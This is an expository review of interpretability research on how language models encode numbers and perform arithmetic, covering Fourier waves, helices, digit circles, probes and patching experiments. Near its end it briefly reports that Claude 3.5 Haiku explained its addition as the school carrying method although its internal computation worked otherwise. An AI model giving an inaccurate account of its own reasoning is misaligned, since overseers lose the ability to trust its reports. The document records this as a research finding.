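The difference is much larger over a long range of numbers. Suppose 1,000 numbers are arranged in a ring, so that the ends don't complicate the calculation, and C falls by a factor of e every 100 steps. The wave with a period of 1,000 then has an eigenvalue about 2,700 times that of the wave with a period of 10, and nearly 29,000 times that of the wave with a period of 2. An embedding with a limited number of dimensions would leave out such weak waves. Smooth statistics can therefore explain a number line with a few bends, but a model that relied on them would encode the difference between odd and even numbers last.

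Short periods require some connection between numbers that aren't close together. For example, numbers with the same last digit might tend to occur together, even if only very slightly. In the ring of 1,000 numbers, where C is 1 at its peak, suppose we add 0.01 to C at every distance that is a multiple of 10. There are 100 such distances, so this adds 1 to the eigenvalue of every wave that repeats exactly after ten steps. These waves have periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The constant wave also gains 1, and the others gain nothing. The eigenvalue for a period of 10 rises from 0.05 to 1.05, about twenty times that of its neighbours. Adding the same amount at every even distance would strengthen only the constant wave and the wave with a period of 2.

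So text could produce Fourier spikes without any arithmetic if it has this kind of regularity. The spikes that Fu and colleagues found in the frequencies of single numbers are suggestive, but the theory requires regularity in pairs of words, because M corrects for how common each word is. The way a model splits numbers into tokens may also contribute. Gemma 2 2B splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues noticed that it represents years with the same last one or two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, in similar ways.

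### Chords, stars and other symmetries

Music is a real example of data in which items some distance apart occur together and a fast wave is the strongest. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory from shifts to any finite group of transformations, and to continuous ones such as rotations of a sphere. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. They proved that if co-occurrence stays the same under all the group's operations, the embeddings are made of the group's basic patterns, called irreducible representations. For shifts around a circle, these are sines and cosines.

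One example is the set of 24 major and minor chords in Bach's 371 chorales. Two operations leave the co-occurrence of these chords almost unchanged: transposition, which moves every note by the same interval, and inversion, which reflects the notes and so exchanges major with minor. A co-occurrence table with exactly this symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the real table. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords accounted for nearly as much.

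The strongest wave in the chord embeddings advances by 150 degrees per semitone, so its period is 2.4 semitones. Two chords a fifth (7 semitones) apart differ by 1,050 degrees on this wave. That is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so the chords are neighbours. This arrangement is the circle of fifths from music theory. The predicted positions match the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement.

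Storan and colleagues also reanalysed how language models represent 188 stars and constellations. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three simplest give an object's position on the sphere, and the next five vary more finely across it. The strongest components came in this order in five of the seven models examined.

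Storan and colleagues found a rougher version of the same structure in word embeddings from four stargazing guides, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 when they shuffled the objects. They had picked these four from 24 astronomy books because co-occurrence in them already correlated with position in the sky, so some agreement was expected. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as large showed no such correlation. The text a model learns from has to contain the symmetry, and they accept that many families of words will have none.

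An older theorem derives Fourier features from a symmetry in what the network computes, without assuming anything about its data. In *Harmonics of Learning*, Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues (2023) considered networks whose output stays the same when a group's operations change the input, such as a network that recognises an image at any rotation. For the networks in the theorem, shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. If shifting the input doesn't change the output, the shifted weights must therefore compute the same function as the original ones. The theorem also assumes that two sets of weights of the same size can compute the same function only if they differ by a phase in each neuron. Shifting a neuron's weights then changes only their phase, which is true only of sinusoids.

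Addition has a symmetry of this type, because adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other leaves the sum unchanged. On a dial with T marks, these shifts form a finite group, as the theorem requires, but for ordinary whole numbers the group is infinite. Still, the same sines and cosines can come from the computation a network has to perform or from its input data, so finding them doesn't show which produced them.

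### Waves that come from the analysis

A third source of waves is the method researchers use to look for them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of a table of covariances. If the covariance between two places or moments depends only on the distance between them, this table has the same form as the table of months, and its eigenvectors are waves for the same reason. Park (2024) derived the same connection in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* for physical systems on a regular lattice, where the components correspond to the waves that fit the lattice.

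Most data about space or time are smooth, so these waves appear in many fields. Some geneticists interpreted gradients and waves in maps of human genetic variation as traces of particular migrations, although PCA produces similar patterns from spatial data in general. In neuroscience, Shinn described the problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). A commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), explains that PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are merely smooth, or that have the same shape at slightly different times.

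*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a case with shifted signals. Suppose that every neuron in a group has the same bell-shaped response z(t), but that researchers record the neurons in separate sessions, so neuron i responds early or late by a small amount τᵢ. With aᵢ as the strength of its response, its activity is approximately

aᵢ · z(t) + aᵢτᵢ · z′(t)

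The second term is the slope of the bell, which is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other. PCA returns it as a separate component, and the next term in the approximation gives a third component with one more swing. The components look like waves of increasing frequency, even though each neuron responded only once.

Researchers can tell an artefact from a periodic code in a language model by changing the range of numbers. Waves that come from smoothness stretch to fit the range. The curve for years has much the same shape whichever first and last year Karkada and colleagues choose, which suggests that its waves have no fixed period in years. A genuine period of 10 should stay at 10 whether the analysis covers a hundred numbers or a thousand. Researchers can also skip PCA and measure the power at each frequency directly. If the data are only smooth, power declines gradually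 from slow waves to fast ones, without a narrow peak at a period of 10.

When Storan and colleagues repeated the analysis of months on a smaller sample of Wikipedia, their predictions matched the embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months. This rules out a chance match, but shuffling the labels is a limited control because it destroys the smoothness of the data along with any periodic code. Smooth data without a periodic code could therefore pass the same test. A better control would use artificial data that are as smooth as the real data but have no periodic component.

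These controls can establish that a period is real, but researchers still need a causal intervention to test whether the model uses it to calculate.

Recording neurons simultaneously removes differences in timing between sessions, but not the effects of smoothness. Changing the method of analysis may not help either, because jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to look for rotations, can find them where none exist, as Dyer and Kording point out. The evidence for grid cells is less vulnerable to this problem, because a single cell's firing visibly repeats across the floor before it is combined with the activity of other cells. The repeating pattern could still reflect regularities in an animal's experience, and Karkada and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the next position from past routes would produce such patterns.

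## Number codes measured in trained language models

Researchers have described several ways that trained language models store numbers: as waves, as separate decimal digits, as a compressed number line, and as something close to the number's spelling. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because each method captures only one part of the model's activity.

### Agreement between models

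Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim of agreement between models in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*. They compared the input embeddings of eight open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, which all have a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. The abstract of the published version, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026), calls the representations "almost perfectly universal".

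Štefánik and colleagues compared models' number embeddings using representational similarity analysis, because embeddings with different numbers of dimensions and arbitrary axes can't be compared directly. Within each model, they computed the similarity between every pair of number embeddings. They then measured the rank correlation between different models' similarities. For every pair of models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random tokens that all the models share, though the Phi models matched the others less well.

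Random tokens are a weak baseline because numbers have an order. Any two models that place neighbouring numbers close together will have correlated similarities between numbers, even if one arranges them on a line and the other on circles. Another ordered set of tokens would have been a stronger baseline.

The spectra give more specific evidence. Štefánik and colleagues reduced the embeddings with PCA, measured the strength of each frequency, and found that all the models had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Chance doesn't explain this match, because a sequence of 1,000 numbers has about 500 possible frequencies, and two random selections of 63 would share only about eight. But the models match in which frequencies are strongest, not in how strong each one is, and the match holds for one particular list length. Smoothness could also explain some of the match, since it would put the lowest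 frequencies on every model's list.

Models with the same spectral spikes do not always have readable residues. Fu and colleagues found these spikes even in older word embeddings and in an LSTM, but a probe could not read the LSTM's residues.

### A probe built from waves

Earlier linear probes could estimate a number from a model's activity but rarely recovered it exactly, which suggested that models store numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, argued that the probes were at fault. A model has only one embedding for 42, so an ordinary classifier tested on 42 has either seen that exact vector before or has never learned the category. Their sinusoidal probe gets round this by describing every number in advance as a list of waves. It gives each candidate number i a score:

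score(i) = (W_out · s(i)) · (W_in · x)

Here x is the embedding, W_in and W_out are matrices learned in training, and s(i) is a fixed list of d values, whose entry j is

sin(i · eʲ · 1000/d) for even j, and cos(i · eʲ⁺¹ · 1000/d) for odd j

W_in reduces the embedding to a few dimensions, and W_out maps the waves into the same space. The probe outputs the candidate with the highest score. Since s(i) is defined for every number, the probe can identify numbers that were missing from its training data.

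Kadlčík and colleagues trained the probe on 95% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every number had been tested. The probe had to choose among all 1,000 numbers for each one it was tested on. Accuracy was close to perfect for nearly all the models, which ranged from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Probes based on a straight line, a logarithmic line or binary digits were less accurate. Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers shuffled the embeddings or replaced them with random vectors.

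The straight-line probe's poor results don't rule out a number line, because even a slightly noisy line would fail the test. An answer counted as correct only if it was within half a unit of the right number on a scale of 1,000. The sinusoidal probe could also succeed without a periodic code, since sums of waves can fit smooth curves that never repeat. Shuffling can't separate these explanations because, as with the months, it removes smoothness as well as any periodic pattern. The results show that number embeddings follow a precise and regular pattern, but they don't identify its periods.

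Irregular embeddings may cause some arithmetic errors. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Only 4 could appear in the addition test, which used operands from 1 to 499. The number 4 occurs in about 0.4% of the possible pairs, but Kadlčík and colleagues found a misread number in 4.6% of the pairs that the model added wrongly. They found no such excess in subtraction, where misread numbers occur in about 0.6% of the possible pairs and in 0.4% of the errors.

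### The exception in the OLMo family

OLMo 2 32B is an exception among the models that Kadlčík and colleagues examined. Its embeddings show little wave-like regularity, its strong frequencies are less distinct from its weak ones, and the sinusoidal probe performs poorly on it. Yet it is good at arithmetic, getting 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, compared with 0.21% and 0.17% for OLMo 2 13B, a smaller model from the same family whose embeddings do show clear waves. One could not have predicted the exception from the model's family or its accuracy.

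"Universal" is too strong, because most of the open models examined share the pattern but OLMo 2 32B is a known exception that nobody has explained. It may store numbers differently throughout, or it may build a periodic code after the embedding, which Kadlčík and colleagues would have missed because they looked for the pattern only in its input embeddings.

### From the embedding to the last layer

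In other models, the code continues past the embedding. Štefánik and colleagues gave language models short sums and trained probes to recover the second number from each layer's activity. They tested the probes only on numbers the probes had not been trained on. The sinusoidal probe again outperformed the other types.

They then used ordinary text from mathematical word problems, dates in legal documents, medical codes and recipes. Some numbers are much more common than others in such texts, so they replaced the original numbers with random ones. Across the layers of six models, accuracy exceeded 90% in most cases and 70% in all but three. The weakest results came mostly from the first and last layers.

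A probe trained on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked well on nearby layers, except the first and last. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the remaining layer, accuracy was between 95% and 100% for the intermediate layers of three models. They attribute this consistency mainly to the residual stream, where a number's code stays unless some layer overwrites it. The design of transformers therefore makes some transfer likely, so transfer doesn't show that every layer uses the code.

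Probes transferred less reliably between kinds of text. Those trained on ordinary text worked about as well on arithmetic prompts, but those trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary text. A probe can evidently learn features of the prompt along with the number. Štefánik and colleagues warn that conclusions from purely synthetic settings may not hold in real use, and much of the research on number codes relies on short sums.

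Models split longer numbers into several tokens, so the activity at the last token has to encode the earlier tokens as well. When numbers of two to six tokens were inserted into recent BBC news articles, a probe at a number's last token recovered the token just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five places back.

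### How a digit code can also be a set of circles

Levy and Geva (2024) began *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* by examining models' errors. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the right answer is 833, for example, the model is more likely to give 823 or 633 than 834. They also asked it which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in only one digit. It was wrong 8% of the time when the hundreds digit differed, 3% for the tens and 6% for the units. If the model compared positions on a number line, it should have made far fewer errors when the hundreds digit differed than when the units digit did.

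They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. For a digit t in base b, the probe finds two directions in which the model's activity comes closest to

[cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

and the angle between the two readings gives the digit. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on 200 others. In base 10, the probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. In most other bases the figure was below 20%, and a single circle for the whole value worked less than 1% of the time. The two models split numbers differently: Mistral uses a token for each digit, while Llama has one token for each number up to 999. So single-digit tokens aren't necessary for a digit code. The Llama probes even worked on some number words from "zero" to "fifty", with 69% accuracy at the best layer, although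 their training included only numerals.

For the units digit, this code is identical to the period-10 circle. For the tens digit, it differs from the period-100 circle. The 4 in 47 is at 144 degrees on its own ten-mark dial, while 47 is at 169.2 degrees on the period-100 dial. The units digit accounts for the difference of 25.2 degrees (7 × 3.6). From 40 to 49, the hand for the tens digit stays at 144 degrees, then jumps to 180 degrees at 50. Over the same range, the hand of the period-100 dial moves 3.6 degrees per number, from 144 to 176.4 degrees, before reaching 180 at 50.

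A circular code for the tens digit is hard to distinguish in a model from a smooth circular code with a period of 100. The tens-digit code changes only once every ten numbers, but a Fourier analysis still puts about 97% of its power at a period of 100. The rest is spread over much weaker waves, the strongest of which have periods of about 11.1 and 9.1. Each tens digit also occupies its own tenth of the smooth circle, so a probe for the tens digit can succeed even if the model has no separate code for it. The same reasoning applies to the hundreds digit and a circle with a period of 1,000.

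Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 don't show whether a model represents digits separately. Any code that depends only on the last digit repeats every ten numbers, so each of its waves must complete a whole number of cycles in ten steps, as waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 do. To test for separate digits, researchers would have to look for jumps in activity, for instance by checking whether activity along the directions for the tens digit changes more from 49 to 50 than from 48 to 49.

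Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama 3 8B uses these directions. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed its activity along the two directions for one digit. Those directions place the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, so the reversal should shift the digit by 5, changing 375 to 325 when applied to the tens digit. The model gave the exact intended number 15% of the time for the hundreds and units digits and 10% for the tens, and about half of all results were close. A comparable change along a straight number line gave the exact number less than 1% of the time.

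This is evidence that the circles affect the output, but not that they are the model's only code. To get these results, Levy and Geva scaled the reversed activity by a factor of 19, the largest at which the model still answered with a number, and most answers still missed the target. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent the number in other forms, or that some of the information had moved to later tokens before layer 3.

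### A compressed number line

Two studies have found that language models also have an ordered code for magnitude that is compressed for large numbers, much like the number line in the brain. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) prompted six models to repeat numbers from 1 to 20 and from groups of 40 consecutive numbers around higher powers of ten. They reduced the models' activity to a single dimension and measured how the gaps between the groups' average positions grow with each tenfold increase. The growth factor, β, would be 10 on an evenly spaced line and 1 on a logarithmic line, where each tenfold increase covers the same distance. A value below 1 means even stronger compression.

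They reduced the dimensionality of the activity with PCA and with partial least squares (PLS), which looks for a direction along which the activity varies with the number. For each method, the results below come from the layer where it worked best.

| Model | Variation kept by PCA | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 31% | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 32% | 0.58 | 1.15 |
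| Mistral 7B | 44% | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 1.33 | 1.93 |

PCA suggests that numbers in Mistral 7B lie on a roughly logarithmic line, while PLS suggests a line on which larger numbers are spaced further apart. AlQuabeh and colleagues prefer PCA because PLS distorts the spacing to fit the target. But the PCA direction in Llama 3.1 8B barely puts the numbers in order, with a rank correlation of 0.41, so its β means little.

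The logarithmic pattern could also come from length, since each tenfold increase adds a digit. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings of matching lengths. The main PCA direction explained less of the variation for letters than for numbers, between 16% and 24%, but it still ordered the strings well in Pythia and Mistral, with rank correlations of 0.89.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences each, averaged the activity for each number and measured the distances between all 325 pairs without reducing the activity to one dimension. Under Weber's law, the smallest noticeable difference between two quantities is proportional to their size. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while differences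 between the numbers themselves explained 14% to 32%. Logarithmic differences also fit the distances better in every layer in the upper half of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The number of digits explained 8% to 15%, compared with 55% to 63% for magnitude.

These results are compatible with circles. Suppose that a model represents numbers by a line and several circles at right angles to one another, as in the generalized helix. The squared distance between the numbers n and m is then

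[f(n) − f(m)]² + Σ 2r² · [1 − cos(2π(n − m)/T)], summed over the circles

where f gives the position on the line and r is the radius of the circle with period T. A circle contributes nothing when n − m is a multiple of its period. All of Cacioli's numbers above 15 are multiples of 10, so the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 add nothing to the distances between them. AlQuabeh and colleagues removed the same circles in another way. They averaged positions over samples from groups of 40 consecutive numbers, and over a full group, waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 cancel out.

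Cacioli planned to test for periodic structure only if the smooth accounts fitted badly. They fitted well, so Cacioli didn't run the test. It would have needed different numbers anyway, and a good fit to the line doesn't rule out circles. Cacioli's finding that logarithmic distances dominate therefore holds for a set of numbers in which periodic structure would be largely hidden.

A model may also have a magnitude code but make little use of it. The distances between numbers in Mistral followed much the same logarithmic pattern as in Llama, but Mistral performed at chance when Cacioli asked which of two written numbers was larger, while Llama was right 99.9% of the time. Changing Llama's activity along the magnitude direction affected its comparisons slightly at an early layer and hardly at all at a later layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest.

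### Numbers as strings

A string of digits can represent a quantity or serve only as a label, as "911" does when it is a telephone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with logarithmic distance and with edit distance, which is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one number into the other. Together the two distances explained 73% of the variation in the ratings on average, while logarithmic distance alone explained 61% and edit distance alone 21%.

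Context changed the relative influence of logarithmic distance and edit distance, but both still mattered. Edit distance alone explained 16% when Marjieh and colleagues wrote numbers in the form int(47), a programming notation for whole numbers, and 31% when they used str(47), which marks a string of characters. Inside Llama 3.1 8B, the outputs of a probe trained to predict logarithmic distance correlated at 0.92 with that distance and at 0.39 with edit distance.

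A code that gives each digit a position on its own circle would produce some of this pattern. The numbers 785 and 685 share two digits, so they have the same positions on two of the three circles. But edit distance counts all digit replacements equally, whereas on a circle 7 is closer to 6 than to 2. Marjieh and colleagues did not include a circular distance in their comparison, so their results can't show whether the models treat digits as characters or as positions on a circle.

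The mixture can lead to wrong decisions. In one test, the models had to choose which of two test tubes, with compound concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a target of 785. Llama 3.1 8B chose the tube with more matching digits in 37% of such cases, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.02% and 0.41%.

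## Interventions on number codes in language models

A linear probe can find a number code that a model never uses, so researchers need causal interventions to test whether the model calculates with it. In activation patching, they run the model on a sum such as 47 + 5 and save the activity at the position of 47 after some layer. They then run the model on 12 + 5, replace the activity for 12 with the saved activity, and let the later layers finish. If the score for 52 rises, the later layers must be using something in the saved activity. Patching the whole vector only shows where the information is. To learn how the model encodes it, researchers can insert a simplified version, such as one that keeps only a few waves, and measure how much of the effect remains.

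Ablation removes activity, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many prompts. Accuracy may then fall because the model needed the missing information, or because the damage itself disrupted later layers. A useful control is to remove a random part of the same size.

### Rough size and last digit

A transformer has attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Zhou and colleagues studied how the two kinds of layer contribute to addition in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers. They first fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly.

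Each layer of the model changed the scores of the possible answers. When the model added 15 and 93, one MLP layer raised the scores of all even numbers. Most layers raised the scores of numbers near 108, and nearly all the attention layers raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2. These patterns are waves across the list of possible answers. A slow wave has a broad peak near the right answer, and fast waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 single out one number under that peak.

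Zhou and colleagues then filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones, which had periods of about 10 or less. The accuracy of the filtered model depended on which layers they filtered:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour and are what would be expected from a coarse-to-fine code. Without slow waves from the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually had the right last digit. Without fast waves from the attention layers, answers were off by less than 6.

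The filters act on the scores of possible answers, so they don't test how the model encodes 15 and 93. An experiment that trained GPT-2 small on addition comes closer to testing this. The model reached only 54% accuracy from a random start, but 100% when it started with number embeddings from a pre-trained model. The embeddings evidently contain something useful for addition, though they contain more than waves.

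### Replacing a number with a point on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the input code directly in models they had not fine-tuned. They used the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of these correctly, Pythia 6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They fitted a generalized helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 to the activity at the first number. Then they replaced the real activity with the fitted point on the helix and measured how much the score of the right answer rose.

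They compared the nine-part helix with three other descriptions of the same activity: its nine largest principal components, a nine-term polynomial, and the circles without the line, which have eight parts. The table covers addition and five other tasks in GPT-J. It gives the rise in score at each description's best layer, as a percentage of the rise from patching in the real activity.

| Task | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
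|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix reproduced 86% of the effect of the real activity. This was more than the principal components reproduced, which capture the directions of greatest variation whether or not the model uses them. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the result doesn't come from a formula flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%. When Kantamneni and Tegmark removed the helix's directions from the residual stream, the model did about as badly as when they removed all the activity at that layer.

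Leaving out the line costs little, but that doesn't make size unimportant. Below 100, the period-100 circle also gives a number's rough size.

The other tasks show that the helix is only part of GPT-J's number code. It does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation is the strongest evidence, because its answer is simply the number a and the helix still loses about a third of the effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not identify the rest of the code.

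### Following 47 + 5 through GPT-J

They propose that the models add by rotating these circles, a procedure called the Clock algorithm after earlier work on small networks trained for modular addition. For 47 + 5, the hands have to move as follows:

| Period | Phase of 47 | Phase of 5 | Phase of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° |
| 100 | 169.2° | 18° | 187.2° |

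GPT-J first represents the two numbers as helices at their own token positions. Attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, copy both helices to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. MLP layers 14 to 18 then combine them into a helix for their sum, 52, and four attention heads contribute a little to this step. MLP layers 19 to 27 and a few late attention heads read this helix and raise the score of "52".

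Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads gives 84% of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers gives 95%. At some layers, a helix for the sum with only nine components describes the activity at the last token better than 27 principal components do.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also looked at single neurons in the MLP layers. About 1% of them were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest were held at their average values. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with the first number, the second number and their sum, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves kept about 75% of the performance.

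Kantamneni and Tegmark know which layers turn the helices for 47 and 5 into one for 52, but not how the layers do this. They suspect that the layers use the angle-addition formulas, but could not isolate that calculation in the model. Small networks can add on circles by a different method, so finding circular inputs and outputs isn't enough to identify the calculation between them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the helix for the sum has a weaker effect than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use additional methods because its MLP neurons multiply two inputs, which GPT-J's do not.

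GPT-J's wrong answers are 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. The low answers are no more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, so a failure to carry does not seem to explain them. GPT-J's final scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also get high scores. This suggests that the fast waves work in these cases but the slow ones fail to pick the right peak.

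Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and tested whether moving along it could perform addition. The fit was very good (R² of 0.997), but for answers below 100, this method gave the right result less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. They regard this result as preliminary, but it shows how precise a number line would have to be for exact addition.

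### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) present the main rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They argue that models combine many narrow rules, each carried out by single neurons, rather than using one algorithm. They studied all four arithmetic operations in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3.

When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain range. Together these neurons raise the score of 158, though no single one determines the answer.

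Nikankin and colleagues identified important neurons by patching in activity from unrelated sums, one neuron at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The researchers then compared each important neuron's activity with a list of possible rules, and assigned a rule if the match passed a threshold. At least one rule matched 91% of these neurons.

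Ablation supported the assignment of neurons to rules. Silencing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy more on sums to which the rule applied than on other sums. Accuracy on the sums to which it applied fell by an average of 29% from a starting accuracy of 95%, which makes sense if other rules also support each answer. Silencing neurons from several rules that apply to the same sum reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number of neurons from rules that don't apply.

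The rules also have gaps. A neuron that usually responds when the first number is even may not respond to 226. The sums that Llama answered wrongly had, if anything, more neurons whose rules applied than the sums it answered correctly, but those neurons added less to the score of the right answer.

Researchers at Anthropic found similar rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum as near 92. Another combines a number ending in 6 with one ending in 9, which makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together they give 95. The last-digit path resembles a memorised addition table, and its feature for 6 plus 9 is also active in different kinds of text, such as a citation where the model must infer a journal's year from its volume number. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.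 When asked how it had found 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the one.

I would expect a helix to produce rules like these, so the accounts conflict less than they appear to.

 

A circle describes many neurons together, while a rule describes when one neuron is active. A neuron that responds to part of the period-10 circle is active for sums with certain last digits, and one that responds to part of the period-100 circle is active for a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. The two accounts still differ, because an exact rotation would work equally well for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules can have gaps. Llama has such gaps, which favours the rules.

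### Months, weekdays and hours in base ten

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 to find the month six months after August. The model does most of this addition in the MLP at layer 18, whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Just 28 neurons there, 0.2% of the layer, account for most of the layer's contribution. Silencing them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

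The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. In questions about time, one period-5 neuron multiplies a signal that is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 by a signal that is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. This is a narrow rule of the kind that Nikankin and colleagues describe. The neuron's output is a vector in the plane of the period-5 circle, and the vectors from all the period-5 neurons add up to one that points to the correct remainder. A set of narrow rules therefore carries out the rotation in this layer. The multiplication inside each neuron is also the kind of nonlinear step needed to add two angles.

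Feucht and colleagues patched activity between tasks to test whether the model uses the same sums to answer questions about months. Inserting activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Conversely, inserting activity from the question about August into an addition prompt made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, this second kind of patch produced the expected sum, or the sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It also produced different answers for sums that give the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, whereas a position on a circle of twelve months would be the same for both.

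They trained probes for the sine and cosine of the sum on addition prompts alone, then used the probes' directions to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", for example, they moved the internal sum from 7 to 6, which should change the answer from July to June. The answers generally shifted to the intended targets in all the tasks.

Probes trained on addition would be unlikely to reveal a period of 12 or 7, so their success doesn't rule one out. The neurons are better evidence against such a period. For example, one period-10 neuron responds to both 06:00 and 16:00, whose hours end in the same digit but are not a multiple of 12 apart. The circle for the answer also appears at the last token only around layers 22 to 25, well after the model has computed the sum. If the model moved around a circle of months, passing December should make no difference,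 but it answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less and only 55% of those with larger sums.

The steering worked only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. For this reason, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, calls their story "compelling, but incomplete." The weekday results are also puzzling, because patching suggests that the model counts Monday as 5, while steering works best if Saturday is 0, which would make Monday 2. The study covers only one model, Llama, and does not explain how the model turns 14 into February.

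### Counting characters to the end of a line

Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different code to track the length of a line of text. To break lines at the right width, it has to compute the current line's character count, the line width, and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the six-dimensional part of its activity that contains the curve representing the character count.

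Removing this part made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. The researchers also changed the model's character count in a text with lines of about 50 characters. The last line had reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten more with its space and full stop, so the model predicted a line break. When they replaced the activity for 42 with the average activity for other counts, the prediction changed to match the new count, even if they changed only the six dimensions.

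The model compares the count with the line width by rotation. An attention head attends most strongly to an earlier token when a vector from the current token and one from the earlier token, both transformed by the head's weights, point in similar directions. In what Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the weights rotate the count curve relative to the width curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The same rotation works for any line width, just as adding 3 on a dial turns the hand by the same angle wherever it starts.

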